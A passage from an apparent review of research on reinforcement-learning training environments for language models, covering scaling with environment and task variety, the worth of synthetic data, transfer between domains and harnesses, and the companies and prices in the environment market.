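On a fixed budget, doubling the attempts per problem means halving either the problems per step or the number of steps. In line with this tradeoff, Tan and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, found that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the compute budget.

### New worlds and new versions of old ones

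The strongest evidence in He and colleagues' paper that variety helps comes from a different experiment that doesn't rely on a fitted curve. A new environment can have a new world, or a familiar world with a new structure, such as different tools or test output. He and colleagues used 64 environments in every run and held tasks, attempts and compute constant, changing only the number of worlds the environments came from.

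| Domain | 1 world, 64 structures | 2 worlds, 32 structures each | 4 worlds, 16 structures each | 8 worlds, 8 structures each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 18.0% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Apps | 28.1% | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Websites | 24.0% | 28.5% | 31.3% | – |

Success rose at every step. The software engineering test used repositories that were absent from training, and the app test required at least one unseen app per task, so what the model learned in those domains carried over to new environments. The website result is less convincing because the test tasks came from the same five sites as the training tasks, so training on more of the sites may only have given the model practice on more of the test.

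From these runs, He and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures. The exponent for structures is about the same as the one for tasks, so adding environments helps more than adding tasks mainly when the environments bring new worlds. They estimate that, at one point in the experiment, matching the benefit of doubling the worlds would have taken three times as many structures per world. Changing only the content, for example by using new random values in an otherwise identical mathematics environment, had an exponent of 0.07.

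All the mathematics environments belong to one world, so the headline exponent of 0.41 measures the effect of adding new structures. In the other domains, the exponent for new structures was only 0.28. He et al. suggest that structural variety matters more when there are no new worlds to learn from. They also note that this variety runs out, because their generator could combine its options into only 384 distinct structures per domain. Someone would have to design new options to get more.

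The experiment covers only 8 worlds at most, and a separate test on repositories covers only 11. The gains were already slowing, and going from four repositories to eight added only 0.9 points. The experiment can't show what happens between 1,000 repositories and 10,000, which is closer to the choice that builders of large coding pools face. However, the comparison of SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE also suggests that more repositories help, since the pool with by far the most repositories gave the best score.

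### What synthetic data is worth

He and colleagues then estimated how much real data a piece of synthetic data can replace. If a pool has D_r real items and D_s synthetic ones, they treat it as equivalent to

D_r + κ·D_s

real items, where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.71, for example, 100 real environments and 100 synthetic ones are worth as much as 171 real ones. They also looked for the ratio of synthetic to real data at which success falls 5% below that of a model trained only on real data. They compared several published generation methods, including the *Agent World Model* pipeline for writing applications, in one common set-up:

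| Synthetic data | Worth of one item when half the data is synthetic | Synthetic-to-real ratio at which success falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.66 to 0.71 | 8.1 to 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.51 to 0.57 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Attempts | 0.31 to 0.42 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

He and colleagues report how much synthetic data can be added to real data before success falls 5% below that of real data alone. For the methods they chose to represent each kind of data, the limits were 9.4 synthetic to one real for environments, 3.4 to one for tasks and 1.4 to one for attempts. By these figures, a company with 25 real environments could add about 235 synthetic ones from the best-performing generator. The limit for tasks is uncertain because, by another of their measures, success still matches that of real data alone at 4.0 to one, which contradicts a 5% drop at 3.4.

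They attribute the order to how much outside checking each kind of data gets. An environment written as code has to run, so an interpreter catches many mistakes at every step. A synthetic task gets a weaker check, since a grader can confirm that it has a correct answer without showing that it is realistic. Attempts sampled from the model repeat its habits. In measurements, attempts drifted from real data fastest and environments slowest as the share of synthetic data grew.

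All these numbers come from one 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics, where an environment is a variant of a Python tool. The generator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a stronger one might produce more useful data. Simulated hospitals or law firms could easily be less useful, because their code can run without errors and still misrepresent how those places work.

### Dividing a budget

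He and colleagues used the exponents, the values of κ and their own cost estimates to work out how to spend a larger budget. For a tenfold increase, they recommend about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many attempts per task and a model 1.8 times as large.

The recipe doesn't follow from the formula. A term with a large exponent shrinks quickly, which leaves less to gain from adding more of that item, so the best plan gradually shifts the budget towards the items with smaller exponents. By the paper's equations, the best number of each item grows with the budget in proportion to 1/(1 + exponent). Attempts should therefore grow fastest and environments slowest, the reverse of the recipe. He and colleagues report that training runs at six budgets agreed with the recipe, so it may still work as a rule of thumb for their set-up.

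They also tested the formula outside the range they had fitted. They used runs with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, at up to 8 times their base budget, to choose a plan for the 14-billion-parameter model at 32 times the base budget. The plan was 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts. The formula predicted 51.7% success in mathematics, and the model achieved 51.3%. A model trained with the same budget, but with almost all of it used for attempts, reached 42.9%.

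That second plan is a weak baseline because it kept the numbers of environments and tasks small however large the budget was. A fairer baseline adapted the Chinchilla rule from pretraining, under which model size and data grow at the same rate. It divided the data budget equally between environments, tasks and attempts, and reached 47.3%, which cuts the recipe's advantage from 8.4 points to 4.0. At budgets up to four times the base, all three plans scored within about a point of one another.

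The test was also tiny by industry standards. The base budget was about five hours on one H100 chip, and the largest run used the equivalent of about 160 hours. Only 384 of the 500 environments had distinct structures, because the generator had run out of combinations.

The best purchase for a company depends on prices as well as exponents. He and colleagues estimate that generating a new environment costs $4.10 and a new task $0.18. New structures and new tasks had similar exponents outside mathematics, so at those prices tasks are the better purchase once there are enough environments for them to be useful. New worlds have the steepest exponent, but they rank first per dollar only if each costs less than roughly $40, including the cost of running it. He and colleagues think a repository with working tests plausibly costs more than that. In software engineering, where attempts are long and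 tests are slow, even their generated environments lost their advantage over tasks when the comparison included all running costs.

### Four hundred puzzle generators

*RLVE* offers a simpler test of variety. Its 400 environments are all puzzle generators. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and in another, it finds a function from its derivative. The program creates the second kind of problem by differentiating a function, and checks the model's answer by differentiating that too, so it never has to integrate, which is harder.

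The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. They did this with four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion, including some that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. All four did better on the 50 test environments with each larger training collection. Even the single environment could generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on it lacked only variety in their tasks.

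Each environment gets harder as the model improves. Training begins at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the highest level in use, the program adds the next level, and once more than four levels are in use, it drops the easiest. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list.

The researchers compared this with fixed ranges of difficulty. With only levels 0 and 1, the 7-billion-parameter model soon solved everything, after which no group of attempts provided any signal. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard, so few groups were useful. The adaptive version did as well as or better than even the fixed range of 0 to 20, which matched the difficulty of the test problems from the same environment. Fixed ranges are even harder to choose for many environments at once. In the run with 256 environments, the highest level the models reached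 by step 400 ranged from 0 to 12 across environments.

A further experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing with the original problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. *BroRL* trained the same model with 512 attempts at each problem and gained about 1 to 1.5 points on its own tests. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but new environments seem to have helped more than extra attempts at the old problems.

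Variety may not account for all of the gain, because the new training also added fresh problems and adaptive difficulty. A separate comparison has the same ambiguity. Another small model scored about 2 points higher on the same six benchmarks when trained on the 400 environments than when trained on DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,000 mathematics problems. DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, whereas the puzzle generators mostly took the researchers' own labour.

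Whether this experiment is evidence about environments depends on how "environment" is defined. In every *RLVE* environment, the model reads a problem and writes an answer, with no tools or software to explore. He and colleagues therefore class *RLVE* as a method of generating tasks. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, too, most of the variety is in the tasks, since sorting a list and solving a Sudoku have different goals and graders but the model interacts with them in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model needs many kinds of problem, but it provides little evidence about whether the model needs many applications.

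### Four kinds of coding problem

The coding study by Sancaktar and colleagues varied the number of kinds of problem while keeping the total at 20,000. One set, written by a model, contained only problems in which the solver writes a function that reproduces given examples. The other set had 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three others: finding an input that produces a given output, predicting the output for a given input, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

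An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on two mathematics benchmarks after training on the mixture of four kinds than after training on a single kind, even though neither version contained mathematics problems as such. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the model trained on the mixture was slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first try but more likely to solve it at least once in ten tries. Training on a single kind improved results on easy problems but worsened them on medium ones, a fault that training on the mixture avoided.

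Sancaktar and colleagues then compared the 20,000 mixed problems with 25,000 real contest problems. For both the Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size, the mixture gave better results in mathematics and a better chance of solving a coding problem within ten tries. Tripling the number of real problems to 81,000 had added little. Two of the other kinds of problem require the solver to trace what a program does, which may be why they helped with mathematics. But the researchers didn't test the kinds one by one, so the benefit could come from one useful kind rather than from variety.

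### Where variety helped less

The gains from adding environments also slow down for tool-using agents. *Agent-World* (2026), a different project from *Agent World Model*, trained models on 10 to 1,978 environments. Training on the full set raised the average score across four test domains from 18.4%, without training, to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came by 500 environments. Some of it must come from the training itself rather than the number of environments.

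A small, carefully checked collection can compete with much larger ones. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, and the model did better on a test of multi-turn tool use than models trained on far more. The paper also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

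If the rules stay the same, one environment may be enough. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world, where they answered questions by looking up invented facts. The agents did about as well in new fictional worlds that shared no facts with the first, including one ten times as large. The Qwen models also learned to search more when a question required more steps. The new worlds differed from the first only in content, so this result is consistent with the finding that new rules require new environments.

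Variety can also create problems. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, mixing incompatible kinds of reasoning can make a model worse at some of them. Different environments may also need different learning methods. On the 36 games in Zhang and colleagues' *AutoEnv*, each method of improving an agent helped a lot in a few games and little or not at all in many others. Choosing the best of four methods for each game would have added about 8 points, compared with about 3 for the best single method, though none of these methods was reinforcement learning.

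Environments also differ in how useful they are. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that as agents improved in the environments they trained in, they got worse in environments they had never seen. The study therefore examines which properties of an environment best preserve a model's other abilities, so that builders can make environments with those properties first. Counting environments doesn't measure these differences in usefulness, even if near-copies are excluded.

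## Whether training in one domain improves others

Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of gradable coding tasks but very few in law or management. How much this imbalance matters depends on transfer, meaning improvement at one kind of work after training on another. If practice at fixing bugs also made a model better at reviewing contracts, a company could train mostly on code and build only a few legal environments. Without transfer, the company would need separate environments for each kind of work.

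### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained by imitation, but the two groups also differed in size, data and design.

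The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model (pretrained, but with little training in following instructions). They trained two copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, and the other trained with GRPO, using only the answer key.

| Test | Before | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
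|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on all 12 tests in the study, while supervised training made the model much worse at several of them. One reason may be that reinforcement learning changed the model less. On one word problem, the base model would have ranked 15 tokens differently in the reinforcement learning model's answer, compared with 390 in the supervised model's answer.

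The size of the transfer is harder to judge. To measure transfer from mathematics to other kinds of reasoning, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, and report 79.6%. The planning test alone accounts for about 87% of that figure because its starting score was low, which makes its relative gain large. Supervised training raised the planning score even more, so that gain isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

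The result also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model hadn't, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model family or the earlier training caused the difference.

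### Which domains help each other

Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 tasks covering mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and "simulation", where the model predicts what a program will do without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one domain at a time.

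Mathematics, code and science scores improved after training in other domains, but logic, simulation and table scores improved substantially only after training on tasks of the same kind. In mathematics and code, training in other domains helped mainly on easier tests and little on competition problems.

Harder training problems also produced smaller gains in other domains. When trained only on the difficult mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME than when trained on the full range, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of short programs. The way GRPO calculates its updates gives companies a reason to filter mathematics tasks for difficulty, but those that do may lose some of the improvement in other domains.

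*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a full set of scores for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers trained it separately on each of four domains, using 5,000 problems per domain. Each cell gives the accuracy at the first and last training steps.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
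| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on, while logic and puzzle scores barely rose unless the model trained on that domain. The moderate science gains from training on mathematics or logic need not reflect a better grasp of science. The science test, GPQA, offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, and after training on mathematics or logic it still scored below 25%.

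The order of training mattered too. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, with the science score at about the level of guessing. Mixing mathematics, science and logic in one run avoided most of these losses. The mixed run scored 95.4% in logic, compared with 88.1% for training on logic alone and 63.8% for the worst order.

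Some combinations do real harm. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and together. These are the average scores for the base version:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
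| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the puzzle score and vice versa, while training on code slightly lowered the mathematics score. Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the coding score by 22.6 points, although mathematics alone had lowered it by only 3.2 and puzzles alone had raised it. Adding code to that mixture prevented the drop and gave the best overall average, though the puzzle score stayed below the level reached by training on puzzles alone. A company may therefore need some tasks from a domain to keep the model from getting worse at it, even if training on other domains doesn't improve it.

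### Transfer between agent environments

All of these tests consist of questions with written answers. An agent also has to cope with unfamiliar actions and responses. Xi and colleagues studied this in the five environments of their curriculum experiment: the shopping site WebShop, the search environment SearchQA, the simulated household ALFWorld, the crafting game TextCraft, and BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid.

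Within one environment, skills learned on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its success rate on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, compared with 81.9% after training on all the tasks. A builder may therefore not need a full set of hard tasks for every application.

Results were much weaker in other environments. The table gives the same model's success rates after training in one environment at a time.

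| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. Across both models, scores in environments they had not trained in rose in 28 of the 40 comparisons, but the gains were far too small to replace training in the environment itself.

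Training on SearchQA, which involves a related skill, produced the largest gain, raising the model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In Xi and colleagues' example, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details.

Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

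Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs. It forgot little, losing about 2 points on average in the first environment, although its TextCraft score fell by 9 points after training on SearchQA. The earlier training usually didn't raise the model's final score in the second environment. Compared with a model trained only there, it scored about 2 points lower on average and higher in just 5 of the 20 pairs, although Xi and colleagues describe its performance as matching or exceeding that model's.

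Training on all five environments at once worked about as well as training on them one after another. One model can evidently learn several environments without much interference, but someone still has to build each of them. The study tested two small models from one family, with default settings, so larger models may transfer more.

### The same tasks in different harnesses

Some failures to transfer may come from a change of harness rather than a change of task. A model that has always edited files with a tool called "file_editor" may struggle when another harness gives that tool a different name. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* tests this by changing the harness while keeping the tasks and software the same.

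The researchers divided a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the format of returned results, the handling of past messages, and the working procedure. Each part had three versions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They chose 18 for training so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared together equally often. Each task appeared in two similar harnesses. They also trained a comparison model on the same pool of general office and computer tasks, with the same budget, but in a single harness.

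The table shows average success over three benchmarks for models trained with GRPO. The unseen variants are 18 other harnesses from the set of 243, and Claude Code is Anthropic's commercial coding harness.

| Model | Tested in | Before | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Unseen variants | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
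| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Unseen variants | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |

On one benchmark, the larger model scored 59.8% in the original harness after training only in that harness, and 59.6% after training in 18 harnesses. The version trained in 18 scored 10.5 points higher in unseen variants, so a company that tested only in its own harness would have missed the benefit of the variety.

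More variety wasn't always better. With the same budget, training in all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training in the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test. Training in a random set of 18 also gave worse results than training in the chosen 18. Behaviour improved most in keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors.

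A company short of tasks can get more from the ones it has by training on them in a new harness, which is inexpensive because it needs no new software, instructions or graders. This can make the model's existing skills less dependent on one set of tools, but it can't teach the model what a contract should contain.

### Habits, prior knowledge and answer formats

Training in one domain can raise scores in another for several reasons. The model may have learned a general habit, such as checking its work or backtracking from an approach that fails. It may have become better at using knowledge from pretraining. Or it may have learned to put its answer where the grader can read it. General habits would reduce the need for new environments the most. Better use of prior knowledge could help in any field that pretraining covered well, perhaps including law and medicine, but the gains would be limited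 by what the model already knows. Learning where to put the answer matters little, because a model needs to learn it only once.

Li and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of format most clearly. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on logic puzzles using one template (the fixed wording placed around each question). The model scored 73.2% on the MATH500 competition problems with that template, but 1.8% with Qwen's usual one. Changing the template can't have removed the model's knowledge of mathematics, so most of the difference must come from how it responded to the template.

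The same data also affected the base and instruction-tuned models very differently. Training on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, cut the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, but the instruction-tuned model's by only 3 points. Training on code raised the base model's score on one set of logic puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%, almost exactly what the instruction-tuned model scored before this training. Large changes in a base model's scores, in either direction, may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

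Format doesn't fully explain the pattern. Cheng, Hao and colleagues continued each run until scores levelled off, by which time the model should have learned the format. They also found the same pattern in the 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better. They suggest that mathematics, code and science improve so easily because they are abundant in pretraining data. This explanation fits their results and those of Yang and colleagues, but neither team measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained.

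Cheng, Hao and colleagues also cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, while other model families benefited much less. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score, a higher score after puzzle training is weak evidence that puzzles teach mathematics. Most of the controlled studies discussed here used only Qwen models.

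The main evidence for general habits is how models' behavior changes after training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a model classify the strategies in Qwen's attempts at 240 questions, 16 per question before mathematics training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later attempts used a strategy absent from the earlier 16. On one programming problem, all 16 earlier attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model never uses binary search on that problem.

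Their theory is that training changes how often a model chooses each strategy, and that these preferences carry over to similar-looking tasks. Suppose a model uses algebra on 20% of attempts, exhaustive search on 30% and estimation on 50%, and training favours algebra and search equally. In the theory's limiting case, the model drops estimation and keeps the other two in their original proportions:

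new share of algebra = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 40%

On a new task that only algebra can solve, the chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 20% to 40%. On a task that needs estimation, it falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore help one domain and harm another, depending on how likely the base model was to use each strategy. Real training rarely removes a strategy completely, so the theory predicts the direction of transfer better than its size.

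For agents, transfer between domains may depend more on a task's demands than on its subject. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* finds that transfer is closely related to how much information the agent must process at each step and how much planning the task requires. Adding information to the same environment was enough to improve results in other domains. Reasoning step by step during training also helped preserve performance in other domains, even when it brought no improvement in the training domain. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise describes environments by the pressures they put on an agent rather than their subject. If this is right, builders should choose environments that demand different kinds of behaviour, and a second simulated shop or office application may add little.

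### Mathematics, coding and larger models

One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other capabilities. The small-model studies support this only in part. Mathematics training raised all 12 scores that Huan and colleagues reported, but it lowered coding scores in Li and colleagues' experiments and had almost no effect on puzzle performance in those of Yang and colleagues. None of these experiments tested long office tasks, which buyers increasingly want.

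Evidence from larger models is mixed. Search and coding environments alone, for instance, didn't improve DeepSeek-V3.2 on outside tool-use benchmarks.

The strongest evidence for broad transfer in a large model comes from coding. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. The grader gave partial credit for each requirement met, but no credit for a repository task if the model broke existing behaviour.

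| Test | Difference from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new harness | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The last row is a gain of only four tasks out of 20, but the combined improvement across the tests is too large to be chance. On DeepSWE, the untrained model's failed attempts typically passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed. After training, it was more likely to cover every requirement, test against the instructions rather than its own code, and avoid breaking what already worked. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than anything new about programming.

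This pattern is consistent with a general habit, but the researchers looked for it only in tasks that the model had newly solved. They also didn't train on other data for comparison, so the gains may not be specific to expert-written tasks, which their employer, Surge AI, sells.

All of these tests involve coding. The closest result to transfer between professions is an earlier one from the same group, in which training a model on office work, with no software engineering tasks, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. For a company with plenty of coding tasks but few office tasks, transfer from coding to office work would be more useful.

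## Who builds environments and what they cost

Training in one domain often helps little in others, so AI companies need environments for many kinds of work. They buy many of these environments and build others with their own staff. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups founded to sell environments. Older data companies have also entered the market, and open-source projects offer some environments for free.

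### Specialist firms

According to Kourabi and Patel, almost all the specialists were at the seed stage, the first round of outside investment, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Mechanize focuses on software engineering tasks. Fleet is one of several firms that build more elaborate environments than simple website copies. HUD's system packages existing programs, runs many instances in parallel, and records every tool call, so customers can trace faults and reuse the recordings in later training.

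Bespoke Labs sells simulations of whole companies, including codebases, logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads, in which agents can practise long, messy jobs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Halluminate sells only finance environments. Shao reports that it has nine employees and has four of the top American AI companies as customers.

### Data companies that moved in

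Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake used to sell mainly human-labelled data, such as solved problems and ratings of model answers. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes Mercor as a company that finds experts and assigns them to projects. Handshake recruits from its job network for students and graduates, and Turing from its pool of technical staff.

Buyers pay these companies partly for supervision and quality checks, but mostly for speed. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys," meaning they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire people itself.

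In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) explains that Mercor's network of more than 5 million experts writes the tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which agents carry out the tasks. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had invested his own money in Deeptune less than four months earlier. He said that a future purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. The companies didn't disclose the price.

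### Teams inside AI companies

One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A company that builds its own environments avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In some fields, such as AI research, it also has better experts than any supplier.

In-house teams still rely on outside experts. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI was building its own team to manage them, and that its contractors work through an internal platform called Feather. xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since its launch. Companies with popular products, such as Cursor, can also turn their users' activity into training tasks.

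### Open collections

Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments it wants in its public library, the Environments Hub. Barber and Denain use the bounty list to show the range of subjects that environments cover. The list includes versions of well-known benchmarks, textbook questions, AI research tasks, and tasks that use MCP servers, which offer tools to a model in a standard format. The Hub's environments run on Prime Intellect's own lightweight code library and don't need containers. OpenEnv, the open-source framework behind Turing's calendar environment, gives builders a common way to connect agents to software.

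Free public collections probably limit what suppliers can charge for similar work. These collections already hold hundreds of thousands of bug fixes, so a company has little reason to pay for more unless they are harder, better checked, or based on code that nobody else has. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups just to turn the startups' private code into environments.

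### Prices per task and per contract

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 in early 2026. One founder had heard of a single task costing $20,000, for especially complex software engineering, but called that rare. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* reports that in July, analysts on a podcast by SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel's research firm, said top software engineering tasks were selling for more than $10,000. The podcast figure covers only the best tasks, so it doesn't prove that prices rose.

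In China, AI companies also buy records of people using software. The table gives prices for these records from industry insiders quoted by Huxiu, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The records show how people work but don't necessarily come with a grader, so they aren't directly comparable with tasks.

| Purchase | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 each | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
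| Rare, complex software tasks | Up to $20,000 each | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Top software engineering tasks | Over $10,000 each | July 2026 | SemiAnalysis, via 许 |
| Supply contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Early 2026 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | November 2026 | Huxiu |
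| Full record of a work process (China) | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | November 2026 | Huxiu |

A researcher at a younger AI company had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. If all the money went on tasks, a $400,000 contract would buy 2,000 tasks at $200 each, the bottom of the usual range, or 200 at $2,000 each, the top. Larger contracts are also common, and one founder said that they often reach seven figures a quarter. Halluminate's sales fit this account. Shao puts its annualized revenue in the middle of the eight-figure range, or around $50 million. If its four big customers provide nearly all of that, each pays about $3 million a quarter on average.

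For workplace software, the tasks can cost more than the environment. If a company buys a website copy for $20,000 and orders 300 tasks for it, the tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000 at the usual prices.

### Why prices vary so much

The highest task price is a hundred times the lowest. Much of the difference probably comes from how much expert time each task takes. A simple spreadsheet task might need an hour's work, whereas 许 describes software tasks that take an engineer a full day to design. But even a well-paid engineer doesn't earn $10,000 a day, so buyers must be paying for more than the design work. Part of the money covers checking the grader, and the supplier also has to recover the cost of tasks that fail the checks.

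Harder tasks also cost more, because the writer has to know where current models fail. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more than training in machine learning. A researcher suggested that a heavy user of Claude Code might be better at finding a model's limits than an AI researcher. People who have both this skill and, for example, ten years of experience in corporate law are presumably scarce and expensive.

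Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At that premium, a supplier would need four or five non-exclusive customers to earn as much from the same tasks. Most of the startups had no more than three customers, so they would usually earn more by selling exclusively. This may explain why most of them worked under exclusive contracts, as Kourabi and Patel found.

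A buyer could get 4,000 or 5,000 non-exclusive tasks for the price of 1,000 exclusive ones. Exclusivity is therefore worth paying for only if keeping the tasks from competitors matters more to the buyer than having several times as many.

### How much money goes to environments

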